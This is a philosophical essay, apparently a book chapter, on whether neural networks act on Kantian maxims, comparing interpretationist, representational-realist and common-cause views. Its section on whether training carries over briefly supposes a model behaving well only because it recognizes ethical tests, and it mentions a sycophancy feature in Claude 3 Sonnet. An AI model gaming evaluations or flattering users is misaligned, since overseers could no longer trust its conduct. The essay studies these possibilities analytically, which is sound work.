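The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) agreed with Dennett that people predict one another very well by ascribing beliefs and desires. But he thought this success needed an explanation, and that the best one is that beliefs and desires are states inside people that cause what they do. Representational realism is the view that having an attitude requires an internal representation with the attitude's content, and that this representation causes behavior. *AI Wellbeing* cites Eric Schwitzgebel's 2011 judgment that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of this view about belief. For a representational realist, a network acts on a maxim only if it contains an intention with the maxim's content and that intention produces the action.

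### Fodor's representational theory

Fodor set out his theory in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). It makes two claims:

1. To have an attitude to a proposition P is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation that means P.
2. Thinking is a causal process in which such representations bring about others.

The computational relation is how the system uses the representation. Philosophers often picture it using boxes. Someone who believes that the customer is a child has a representation with that meaning in the "belief box" and relies on it when drawing conclusions and making decisions. If the same representation were in the "desire box", the person would look for ways to make it true. The boxes stand for roles and need not be places in the brain.

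The second claim raises the problem of how a meaning can cause anything. Fodor takes his answer from computers. A program can follow the rule "from a sentence of the form *X and Y*, write down *X*" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols. It still reasons correctly, because *X* is true whenever *X and Y* is true. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) explains Fodor's view that an attitude has its causal powers because of a syntactic structure that reflects its meaning. Fodor's "language of thought" is the system of internal symbols with such a structure, and it need not be English or any other spoken language.

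Fodor held that a system's thoughts must be explicitly represented, but that the rules leading from one thought to the next may be built into the machinery without being stated anywhere. Dennett's chess program contains no representation of getting its queen out early, so on Fodor's theory this is not one of its goals, however well ascribing that goal predicts the program's moves. In the same way, training might shape a network to charge fair prices without giving it any representation of doing so, in which case the network would conform to a maxim without acting on it.

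Kant makes a similar distinction in the *Groundwork*. He writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. This favors the realist, although Kant's word for representation, *Vorstellung*, covers much more than symbols arranged like a sentence.

### From concepts to an intention

A maxim has parts for the circumstances, the action and the end, but finding those parts in a network would not show that it holds the maxim. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the concepts a system uses from its propositional attitudes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing which proposition a system represents doesn't tell us its attitude towards it. A system that represents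 that members of some group are often denied loans might believe this, want it to be true, or merely suppose it in order to work out what would follow.

| What researchers have found in the pricing network | What is still open |
|---|---|
| The concepts *inexperienced customer*, *fair price* and *good name* | How they combine |
| A representation of charging inexperienced customers the fair price in order to keep a good name | Whether the network believes, wants, supposes or intends this |
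| An intention with that content | Whether it caused this particular sale |

The order of a maxim's parts matters as much as their presence. Suppose one merchant charges fair prices to keep a good reputation, while another keeps a good reputation so that he can keep charging fair prices, because dishonest rivals would otherwise take over the trade. Both use the same concepts, but fair prices are a means for the first merchant and an end for the second. A list of active features would not distinguish them, so a realist also needs evidence of how the network binds the features together.

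The bound representation must then function as an intention. An intention differs from a desire in that it settles what to do. Someone can want to charge a fair price and still be undecided about whether to do it. An intention also leads the agent to look for means and to act when the circumstances arise. Chalmers notes that philosophers can also treat intention as an attitude to an action rather than to a proposition. This makes little difference for maxims, since the agent would still have to represent the action together with its circumstances and end.

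A merchant keeps his maxim even while asleep. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which persist while inactive, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. A realist should therefore expect a maxim to have a lasting basis in the weights and to appear in the activations when the network sets a price.

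### Why prediction may not be enough

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best known argument that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one is intelligent. Block imagines programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. The list would be enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

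This machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant games are therefore no evidence that he is brilliant.

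A shop could in principle run on such a table, with a price for every possible customer and history. Suppose the clerks who fill it in all follow the prudent merchant's maxim. The table then gives the prudent merchant's price in every case, including trials in which no customer could learn of an overcharge. By Dennett's criterion, the table seems to act on that maxim, because the maxim is far shorter than the table and predicts every entry. But the table contains only customers and prices, and nothing in it represents a good reputation, which was the clerks' goal when they wrote the entries.

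The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, that allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible counterexample can refute. Followers of Dennett could also accept that the table has the maxim. They would then have to say that a system can have a maxim even when no part of it has anything to do with its supposed end.

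Block's argument supports a weaker claim than Fodor's theory. It excludes one way of producing behavior, and Block admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing a system needs to be intelligent. The argument also does not show that language models lack maxims. Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that these models are not lookup tables, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

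Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives a more practical reason to examine a system's internals. When a child passes a psychological test, the behavior is only part of the evidence that the child is thinking. We also know that children's brains resemble adults' and share their evolutionary history. This background helps rule out mimicry, and we don't have it for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its handler's unintended cues.

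A further argument is that predicting an action is not the same as explaining it. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but does not explain it. Dennett also regards goals as causes, so both sides accept that a maxim should explain what an agent does. They differ over cases in which an agent has two sufficient reasons. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a woman named Alice who wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She believes that she can do either at her office, and she goes there. According to everyday psychology, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though she would otherwise have gone to send the e-mail.

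Kant's shopkeeper could be in the same position. Suppose he cares about his reputation and also believes that honesty requires fair prices, and either motive alone would make him charge them. The moral worth of today's sale depends on which motive moved him. Removing just one of them would not change the price. If he still charged a fair price when nobody could learn of an overcharge, that would show that honesty *can* move him by itself, but not that it did so in the ordinary sale.

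For a realist, the further fact is that one representation was active in producing the price and the other was not. An interpretationist can look for finer differences in behavior, such as whom Alice looks for when she arrives, but must deny that there is any further fact if there are no such differences. This is the best argument for realism about maxims in particular, because Kant's idea of moral worth assumes that there is such a fact. The argument doesn't show that there always is one, or that the active state must have the structure of a sentence.

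### The argument from systematicity

Fodor's case for sentence-like structure begins from the observation that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we should expect this systematicity if thoughts consist of parts that can recombine. If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, a mind could easily be capable of one of these thoughts but not the other. They argued that neural networks either cannot account for systematicity or account for it only by implementing a traditional symbol system.

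Maxims seem to need this kind of structure. An agent who can adopt fair dealing as a means to a good reputation should also be able to consider a good reputation as a means to fair dealing. Kant's test also depends on recombination, since the tester replaces "I" with "everyone" and keeps the rest of the maxim. An outside tester can do this on paper for a network that can't do it itself, but an agent that tests its own maxims has to do it internally.

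The evidence on networks is mixed. Millière and Buckner review experiments in which researchers train transformers on artificial data and hold back certain combinations for the test. The networks are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. Yao and Koller (2022) found that the networks failed almost completely at new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later researchers attributed part of this failure to quirks in the format of the tests' answers, and transformers did much better without those quirks. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes, but critics found that it failed on trivial variations.

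Millière and Buckner also cite studies that found mechanisms for binding things to their properties. They conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations, and that philosophers still dispute whether these amount to a language of thought. Even a language model that was clearly systematic might understand both of the reversed maxims when it reads them without intending either. A network that only sets prices might never recombine anything, in which case systematicity would give no reason to think its policy has parts.

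### How an internal state gets its content

Nothing labels a pattern of activations as meaning "fair price", so a realist has to explain what gives it that meaning. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and that information must guide what the system does next. Probes test whether the state carries the information, and interventions on the activations test whether the system uses it.

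A language model might continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Researchers might train a probe to read from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If removing only this information makes verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using it.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose that flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Many philosophers reply that the state represents flies because natural selection favored it for detecting them, which makes detecting flies its *function*. In a network, training can play the part of selection. Fodor gave a different answer, first published in *Psychosemantics* according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental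 Content*. A cleverly painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Zebras would still trigger it if painted mules did not, so the concept means "zebra".

These accounts work fairly well for the circumstances in a maxim. A state that means "this customer is a child" can correlate with children, affect the price, and be wrong about a short adult. The end is harder to account for. It usually lies in the future, so the state can't yet carry information about it, and the state's content must depend mainly on how the system uses it. On one causal theory, a desire to eat ice cream represents ice cream because it tends to make people eat ice cream. But a state that makes the pricing network charge fair prices also tends to produce a good reputation, satisfied customers and repeat sales, so its effects don't show which of these is the end. The function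 that training gave the state doesn't settle this either if training rewarded all of them together.

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, raised the general problem in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. She thought that no available account, whether based on information or function, could pick out content as precise as people assume mental representations have. If she is right, looking inside the network may narrow the candidate ends but still leave more than one.

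### Whether networks have separate beliefs and intentions

Alice's case makes sense only if her two desires are separate enough for one to act without the other. Ramsey and colleagues argue that everyday psychology assumes this about all propositional attitudes, an assumption they call propositional modularity. It has three parts:

- **Functionally discrete.** A person can gain or lose a single belief while the rest stay the same. Someone might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.
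- **Semantically interpretable.** Each state has a content, and general laws about thinking refer to that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- **Causally active.** The states produce other attitudes and behavior, and on a given occasion one may be at work while another is idle.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set, so it had done more than memorize.

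Ramsey and colleagues could not find any part of Network A that stood for a particular sentence. Every answer involved many of the weights, and each weight helped to store many sentences. They trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional computer model of memory, this would have added one separable item. Network B's weights differed from Network A's throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature of their units and weights that made this so.

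They conclude only that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs or other propositional attitudes. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can conclude instead that human memory works differently. We have no such prior certainty that a trained network has beliefs. If the pricing network stores everything in this way, it makes no sense to ask whether concern for reputation or concern for honesty produced a price, and a realist should deny that the network acts on either maxim.

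Critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas people keep many beliefs for years. Dispositions to produce such patterns do last, but Ramsey and colleagues thought the dispositions in these networks were too entangled for one to act without the others. They conceded that the network might contain a hidden code that keeps its propositions separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

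That concession matters more now than it did in 1990. A network with four hidden units could not give each of sixteen sentences its own unit, but large networks have far more units, and sparse autoencoders can pick out features that are invisible in single units. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), report that researchers have found thousands of such features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and can steer the model with them. This weakens the claim that networks store everything inseparably. However, most of these features correspond to concepts, while Ramsey and colleagues were arguing about whole propositions.

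Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, cause its behavior, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations so that a square appeared to hold a different piece, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Another study found that Llama 2, a language model, had internal coordinates for places that closely matched real geography.

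From this and similar work, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. This evidence has some limits. Millière and Buckner cite later findings that Othello-GPT relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent model of the board. They also see no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win.

Beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as representations, and Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether language models have these dispositions. For them, the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the chatbot promoting goals. They think the behavior of language models in games suggests goals and plans but does not settle the question. This gap is serious for maxims because a language model could represent customers, fair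 prices and reputations accurately, and use those representations to predict what a merchant would do, without having any intention about prices.

### Goals stored as sentences

Some programs seem to avoid this difficulty because they store their goals in plain English. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville, including the one that organized a party. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program keeps a file of sentences describing what the agent observes. The language model GPT-3.5 rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the file and guides what the agent does.

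Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something if its file contains a sentence with that content, and desires something if the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". Whether a sentence is a belief or a desire depends on how the program has the language model process it.

These agents do very well on the three conditions of propositional modularity. A programmer can delete one sentence and leave the others unchanged. Anyone can read what each sentence means. The program retrieves only some of the sentences for a particular decision and keeps a record of which ones could have played a part. A shop owner who used such an agent could write the prudent merchant's maxim into the file word for word, with its circumstances, action and end in the right order.

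But a sentence in a file is not yet an intention, just as people write resolutions in their diaries and ignore them. Because of its training, the language model that reads the file might charge fair prices whatever the file contained. It might also follow the part about fair prices and ignore the part about the shop's good name. The owner could test whether the stated end matters by changing only that end, say from "to keep my shop's good name" to "to win customers from the shop next door", and presenting cases where the two ends require different prices. If the change never affected the prices, the agent would not be acting on the stated end.

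A second difficulty is that the words in the stored sentence get their meanings from English speakers, whereas Fodor wanted mental representations to have meanings that did not depend on anyone reading them. In this agent, the language model has to read the sentence, so whether the agent intends to keep a good name depends partly on how the model represents a good name and what it does with that representation. Storing goals as text provides a representation with sentence-like parts, but does not show that the agent holds it as an intention.

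### The charge of human chauvinism

Denying maxims to a machine because of its internal processing may seem parochial, a complaint Block anticipated in his discussion of intelligence. He imagines Martians who trade with people, contribute to their journals and make enjoyable films, but turn out to process information quite differently. One species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates everything into a logical notation. Block agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument rules out only certain kinds of process as sources of intelligent behavior, such as looking up every reply. Grzankowski likewise accepts that intelligence could take alien forms and run on silicon.

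Fodor's theory is more exposed to the charge because it requires a particular kind of structure, rather than just excluding a few processes. A realist can answer that the structure comes from the maxim, not from human biology. If a maxim relates an action to circumstances and an end, whatever represents the maxim must somehow represent that relation. This is fair, but it does not show that the representation must resemble a sentence. A map can represent that a river lies between two towns without containing a subject or a verb. Chalmers allows for such cases with generalized propositional attitudes, which include map-like representations and even a thermostat's aim of reaching 70 degrees.

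In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the demand for inner representations as a starting point and begin instead from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question and answers it. They argue that mental states come in networks and that nothing can answer a question without beliefs and intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT has both, and that we can know this without inspecting its mechanisms. In their view, mechanistic interpretability cannot help us discover the mental states of language models at all. One of their replies to critics, which they call bootstrapping, is that if answering questions does require internal representations, ChatGPT must have them, because it answers questions.

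Cappelen and Dever are right that people credit one another with minds without examining their brains, and that describing a system's machinery does not show that it is *only* machinery. They compare the skeptic to someone who says that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. But Block's machine would also seem to answer questions, and learning how it works gives us a good reason to stop describing it that way. Observing that a system answers questions therefore cannot make its internal workings irrelevant, because learning about them might lead us to withdraw the observation.

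Their conclusion is also too weak to justify ascribing a maxim. If answering a question requires some intention, then a network that answers questions has one, but we cannot infer which one. Everyday observation can show that the shopkeeper meant to charge a child the fair price, but not for what purpose.

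## The view that a maxim is a single internal cause of many actions

Dennett and Fodor disagreed directly about a chess program that keeps bringing its queen out early. In "A Cure for the Common Code", a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reports that the designer of a rival program said, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But that aim was not written anywhere in the program, and the tendency emerged from its other processes. Dennett saw no reason to expect everyday talk of beliefs to correspond more directly to the workings of the mind.

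Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* by distinguishing rules, which can go unstated, from the data they work on, which the system must represent, such as the positions of the chess pieces. People also follow unstated rules when they infer Q from "P" and "if P then Q". Some rules must stay unstated, because something has to apply the stated ones. As Chandler (2000) explains in *On Being Inexplicit*, Fodor treated looser ascriptions as derivative and compared them to old uses of the word "water". People called many liquids water until chemists found that H₂O was what quenched thirst. Similarly, Fodor thought, ascribing a belief explains behavior only when an internal state with that content helps cause the behavior.

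### A network that always keeps its promises

Suppose a network negotiates for a company and always keeps its promises. It delivers on the day it named, keeps secrets, and honors a discount even after prices have risen. It represents each promise and its due date, but researchers can find nothing in it that represents the rule "keep promises".

An interpretationist would say that this network acts on a maxim of keeping promises if the maxim, including its end, predicts the network's choices better than its rivals do. A follower of Fodor would say that the network conforms to the maxim without acting on it. But a maxim leads from a situation to an action, so it is at least as much like a rule as like data. The network might represent "I promised to deliver by Friday" and then form an intention to deliver by Friday. Both states would have content, but the step between them could follow an unstated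 rule of the kind Fodor allows, and the maxim might be that rule.

A rule can also be unstated in several ways. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes three ways in which a chess program might bring its queen out early without representing that aim:

- **Through the order of its steps.** The program considers its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. Its scoring favors aggressive moves, which are rare early in the game, so it reaches the queen too soon.
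- **Through its surroundings.** The program uses weak tactics to control the center of the board, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Cummins says that the goal is then really the opponent's.
- **Through an instruction.** The program executes the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen".

The negotiating network could keep its promises for any of three reasons. It might fill its schedule with existing commitments before it looks at new offers. Its customers might ask only for promises that are easy to keep, in which case it could start breaking promises once it dealt with other customers. Or it might have something like an instruction to keep promises. While conditions stay the same, the prediction that it will keep its promise is equally good in all three cases.

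Cummins denies that a system believes an instruction just because it executes it. A rubber band, for example, executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". The chess program can reason from its representation of the board and correct that representation, but it cannot use its instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. Cummins still regards executed rules as the basic explanation of what a system does, because without them nothing the system knows could lead to behavior. This leaves room for a third view, on which a maxim requires more than predictive success but less than a sentence-like representation.

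### Tacit knowledge of a rule

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a view of this kind to explain how people can know the rules of a language without being able to state them. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both theories give the same hundred meanings, so we can't tell which one a speaker tacitly knows just by checking that the speaker understands every sentence.

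Evans proposed looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. Someone who has a single rule for a name and forgets it loses all ten sentences containing that name and keeps the other ninety. If someone who had memorized all hundred meanings separately forgot ten at random, the chance of those being exactly the ten containing that name would be about one in 17 trillion. Similarly, a speaker with a separate rule for each word who learns a new predicate from one sentence will understand it with the other nine names too. Davies added that if one state lies behind every use of a name, correcting a mistake about what the name means should change the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences together.

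On this account, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if one causal factor explains all the performances that the rule covers. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. Conformity depends only on outputs, so a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. For tacit knowledge, the rule must describe an internal structure that guides the behavior, even though the system doesn't state the rule.

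Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that large language models can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. Part of this evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who found that activity in a language model's middle layers was crucial to its output that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. According to Chalmers, when researchers adjusted the relevant layer so that the model output "Rome" instead, it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". So one factor contributed to several of the model's answers about the tower, but not to all the answers that would change together in a person.

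### One factor or fifty habits

The common-cause view holds that a network acts on a maxim if one internal factor explains all the actions that the maxim covers, whether or not the network contains a statement of the maxim.

Two hypothetical networks deal with fifty kinds of promise, such as those about deliveries, refunds and secrets, and both keep every promise. One has a single factor that makes any promise influence its choices, while the other has learned a separate habit for each kind.

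| What researchers do | Network with one factor | Network with fifty habits |
|---|---|---|
| Disable whatever makes it keep delivery promises | It stops reliably keeping promises of all fifty kinds | It stops reliably keeping delivery promises but keeps the other 49 kinds |
| Retrain that same part to disregard promises about refunds | It tends to disregard other promises too | Only its conduct over refunds changes |
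| Present a fifty-first kind of promise | It will probably keep it | Its habits give no particular reason to expect this |

Only the network with one factor acts on a general maxim of keeping promises, while the other has at most fifty narrower maxims. A shop that runs on a giant table of prices has no maxim, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. The entries do have a common cause in the policy of the clerks who filled in the table, but that policy is not part of the table.

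This test needs a control, because destroying a network's ability to read would also stop it from keeping its promises. Researchers must be able to remove the promise-keeping factor while leaving the network able to understand what it promised and to perform the same actions for other reasons. Network A, the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained on sixteen sentences, would probably fail this test, since each of its weights helped to store many sentences.

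Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion groups networks with distributed storage together with look-up tables, and proposes changing the criterion to avoid this counterintuitive result. Someone who applies the common-cause view to networks can reduce the problem by counting a factor spread over many units as a single cause if researchers can change it without changing much else.

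The view also suggests how general a maxim is, which Kant scholars have found hard to settle. A maxim is as general as the internal factor that causes the actions. If that factor responds to promises made to customers but not to suppliers, then the circumstances in the maxim should specify customers. This also limits how narrowly a maxim can be tailored. Nobody could honestly ascribe the maxim "when my name is John Doe, I lie to get easy money" unless the name affected the factor that produced the lies.

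The end is harder to identify. One clue is which other actions share the cause. If the promise-keeping factor also makes the network answer complaints quickly and hide its mistakes, the end may be a good reputation. But training might also produce a rule with no further end. Cummins compares a novice repairer, who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that the plug needs checking, with an expert, who just checks it. If training made promise-keeping automatic in this way, a good reputation might be an end of the people who trained the network, but not of the network.

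### Maxims as causal laws

The common-cause view has support in Kant scholarship. Mandle interprets a maxim as a causal law that applies to only one agent. Kant held that a cause makes its effect necessary, so wherever there is a cause there is a law. One of Kant's examples is a ship driven downstream. The law is roughly that a current carries floating objects along. Mandle points out that, under this law, the ship would also have gone downstream with one more sailor aboard or if it had been painted red. The law has limits, since an anchor or a strong enough wind could have stopped the ship.

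Kant called the will a kind of causality, so the actions an agent wills must follow laws. On Mandle's reading, these laws are the agent's maxims. If everyone adopted a maxim, it would in effect become a law of nature, and Kant asks us to imagine this in one version of his universal law test.

To ascribe a maxim, we have to work out what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If it was no accident that the shopkeeper charged a child the fair price, he would still have charged it if the child had been taller, had come five minutes later or had bought something else. We can find evidence of his end by considering what he would do if an overcharge could never hurt his business. He need not have been conscious of the maxim or have deliberated.

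This suits the common-cause view, because a law can govern what an agent does without the agent having stated it. But it does not settle whether the actions come from one factor or fifty habits. Fifty habits that covered every possible promise would support the same conclusions as a single factor about what the network would do in other circumstances. To deny that they amount to one maxim, we also have to say that fifty laws with similar results are not one law. Kant offers limited help with this. Mandle explains that when something has several causal powers, Kant thinks reason should look for a more fundamental power that unifies them, but does not claim that there must be one.

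Besides a common cause, Mandle requires that an agent be able to reflect on her actions and determine her maxims through practical reason. This ability makes her responsible for her maxims even when she acts without thinking. A network could have a single promise-keeping factor but lack this ability. On Mandle's full account, that factor would be a causal law of the network's behavior but not a maxim.

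### Which reading of Kant fits which view

Kant's readers disagree about what maxims are, and three of their answers correspond roughly to the three views of what makes an ascription true.

| What a maxim is | View it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The specific intention behind an act | Representational realism | The agent has to represent this act and its end in order to intend them |
| A general policy | Interpretationism | The policy shows in a pattern of choices, and the agent may be unaware of it |
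| A causal law that applies to one agent | Common-cause view | The law explains actions by what produces them |

The specific-intention reading has trouble with spontaneous acts. Birondo's *Kantian Reasons for Reasons* discusses an example from Rüdiger Bittner in which someone about to give a talk sees a long-lost friend in the audience and greets her at once. The greeting is intentional, but Bittner says the speaker never went through a stage of intending to greet her. If every such act has a maxim, the maxim can't be an intention the agent formed beforehand for that act.

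Birondo answers with Onora O'Neill's version of the policy reading, in which a maxim is the underlying intention that a person's more specific intentions serve. Someone who makes coffee for a new visitor has many specific intentions, such as which mug to use, but they all serve the underlying intention to make the visitor feel welcome. O'Neill later became uncomfortable with the word "intention" because people can be unaware of their own maxims. That helps the interpretationist, but a realist can reply that even an underlying intention needs a representation. O'Neill also writes that maxims "guide and control our more specific intentions", which sounds like a description of a common cause. So the policy reading fits interpretationism best but does not require it.

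Birondo's own proposal is closer to the common-cause view. It distinguishes an agent's reason for acting from the maxim, which explains why that reason moves the agent. In Kant's example of a man holding a deposit that nobody can prove, the man's reason for keeping the money would be the lack of a record, and his maxim of increasing his wealth would explain why that lack matters to him. In a network, the facts of a case appear in the activations, while the weights determine what effect those facts have. Someone who looked for such a maxim only in the activations might find the facts it makes important but miss the maxim.

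### Whether training carries over

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether a principle behaves as one thing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) compared ways of improving the conduct of older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but not its results in separate audits.

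Giving advice is different from acting on it. If separate habits produce the first copy's advice and conduct, training the advice should change the conduct little. If the conduct improves too, that is evidence of a shared cause. If the second copy improves only on cases like those in its training, it has probably acquired something closer to a single new habit.

Training meant to give a model a general trait, such as honesty, might likewise change its behavior only in narrow contexts. On the common-cause view, one would naturally conclude that the training had produced narrow maxims, or none, rather than the general principle the trainers intended.

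On Mandle's account of weak maxims, a person who sincerely adopts a maxim of beneficence may still pass up most opportunities to help because she puts other maxims first. If she never helped anyone, we would say she had not adopted the maxim, whatever she believed about herself. A network might similarly have a general factor that other factors usually outweigh. If so, weakening those other factors should make the trained behavior appear in more contexts.

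Carry-over does not prove a common cause either. Advice on ethical dilemmas covers many situations, so training on it could instil many habits at once. Networks also tend to treat similar inputs alike, so a habit can spread to cases that resemble the training examples without any general principle behind it. Even if there is a common cause, it may not be the one the trainers wanted. A model that had become better at recognizing ethical tests might behave well in all of them, but its maxim would then be about tests. Or the training might have strengthened a general persona that includes honesty as only one part. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found the suspected cause, changed it directly, and saw the model's advice and conduct change together while its other abilities stayed the same.

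### Objections from both sides

An interpretationist may think there is no point in requiring a common cause. People call a friend principled without checking whether her reliability has one cause or many. If both networks keep every promise, the same short description summarizes both records, so by Dennett's test the networks show the same real pattern.

But the networks behave differently after damage or retraining, and may also differ when they meet a new kind of promise. An interpretationist can count these differences as more behavior to predict, and then the two views will usually agree. The views still disagree about a network whose fifty habits cover every possible promise and which nobody ever alters. The distinction would not help anyone predict what that network will do. It could still matter to a Kantian, who judges an action by the principle behind it, because the only thing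 behind a delivery in that network is a habit about deliveries.

Realists object that a common cause need not have content. Chalmers gives the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so Chalmers suggests that the feature may correspond to a disposition or character trait. Such a feature might cause many flattering replies without representing any principle of flattery. Fodor made a similar point about planets, whose motion fits Kepler's laws but is not caused by a representation of those laws.

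Chandler answers the planet example by appealing to function. Traits of organisms and machines can have functions, but planets' movements are not adapted to anything. For Chandler, a system can tacitly desire an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about. Chandler interprets the chess program this way, but the account does not fit the versions in which the program moves its queen early by accident rather than by design. The account is also very permissive, since Chandler applies it to a fungus that catches roundworms in a loop and strangles them.

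A stricter condition, which Chandler attributes to Fred Dretske, works better for maxims. Dretske describes a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a light flashes. The rat has internal states for its hunger and for the light, but none for the fact that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske says the rat tacitly believes this fact, because the tacit belief connects states that do have content. A planet fails this condition because it has no such states to connect, but a promise-keeping factor could meet it by leading from a representation of what the network promised to an intention to do it.

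Even so, a network could not reason about a rule that it merely executes. Someone who discovered the promise-keeping factor could write down the corresponding maxim and apply the universal law test to it, but the network could not. Moral worth is a greater difficulty for this view, because it depends on the agent's incentive. A factor could make a network keep its promises without the network seeing anything good in keeping them.

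## When rival maxims predict the same behavior

Whatever it takes to have a maxim, we still have to work out which one a network has, and several usually fit what it has done so far. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible ascriptions equally well. This often doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions. In "Real Patterns", Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern, which captures some order in what Jones treats as noise, and budgets for fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett says there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

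A Kantian can't be so relaxed, because two maxims that predict equally well may get opposite verdicts from the universal law test.

### Two maxims for one record

Suppose that a courier company uses an AI agent to schedule its deliveries, and the agent promises each customer a day. It has kept its word in all of its first 100 cases. Keeping it paid every time, because the customer would have noticed a late parcel and gone elsewhere. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At least two maxims fit this record:

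- Honest maxim: "When I have made a promise, I keep it for its own sake, because I owe it to the customer."
- Profit maxim: "When I have made a promise, I keep it only if that pays, in order to earn as much as possible."

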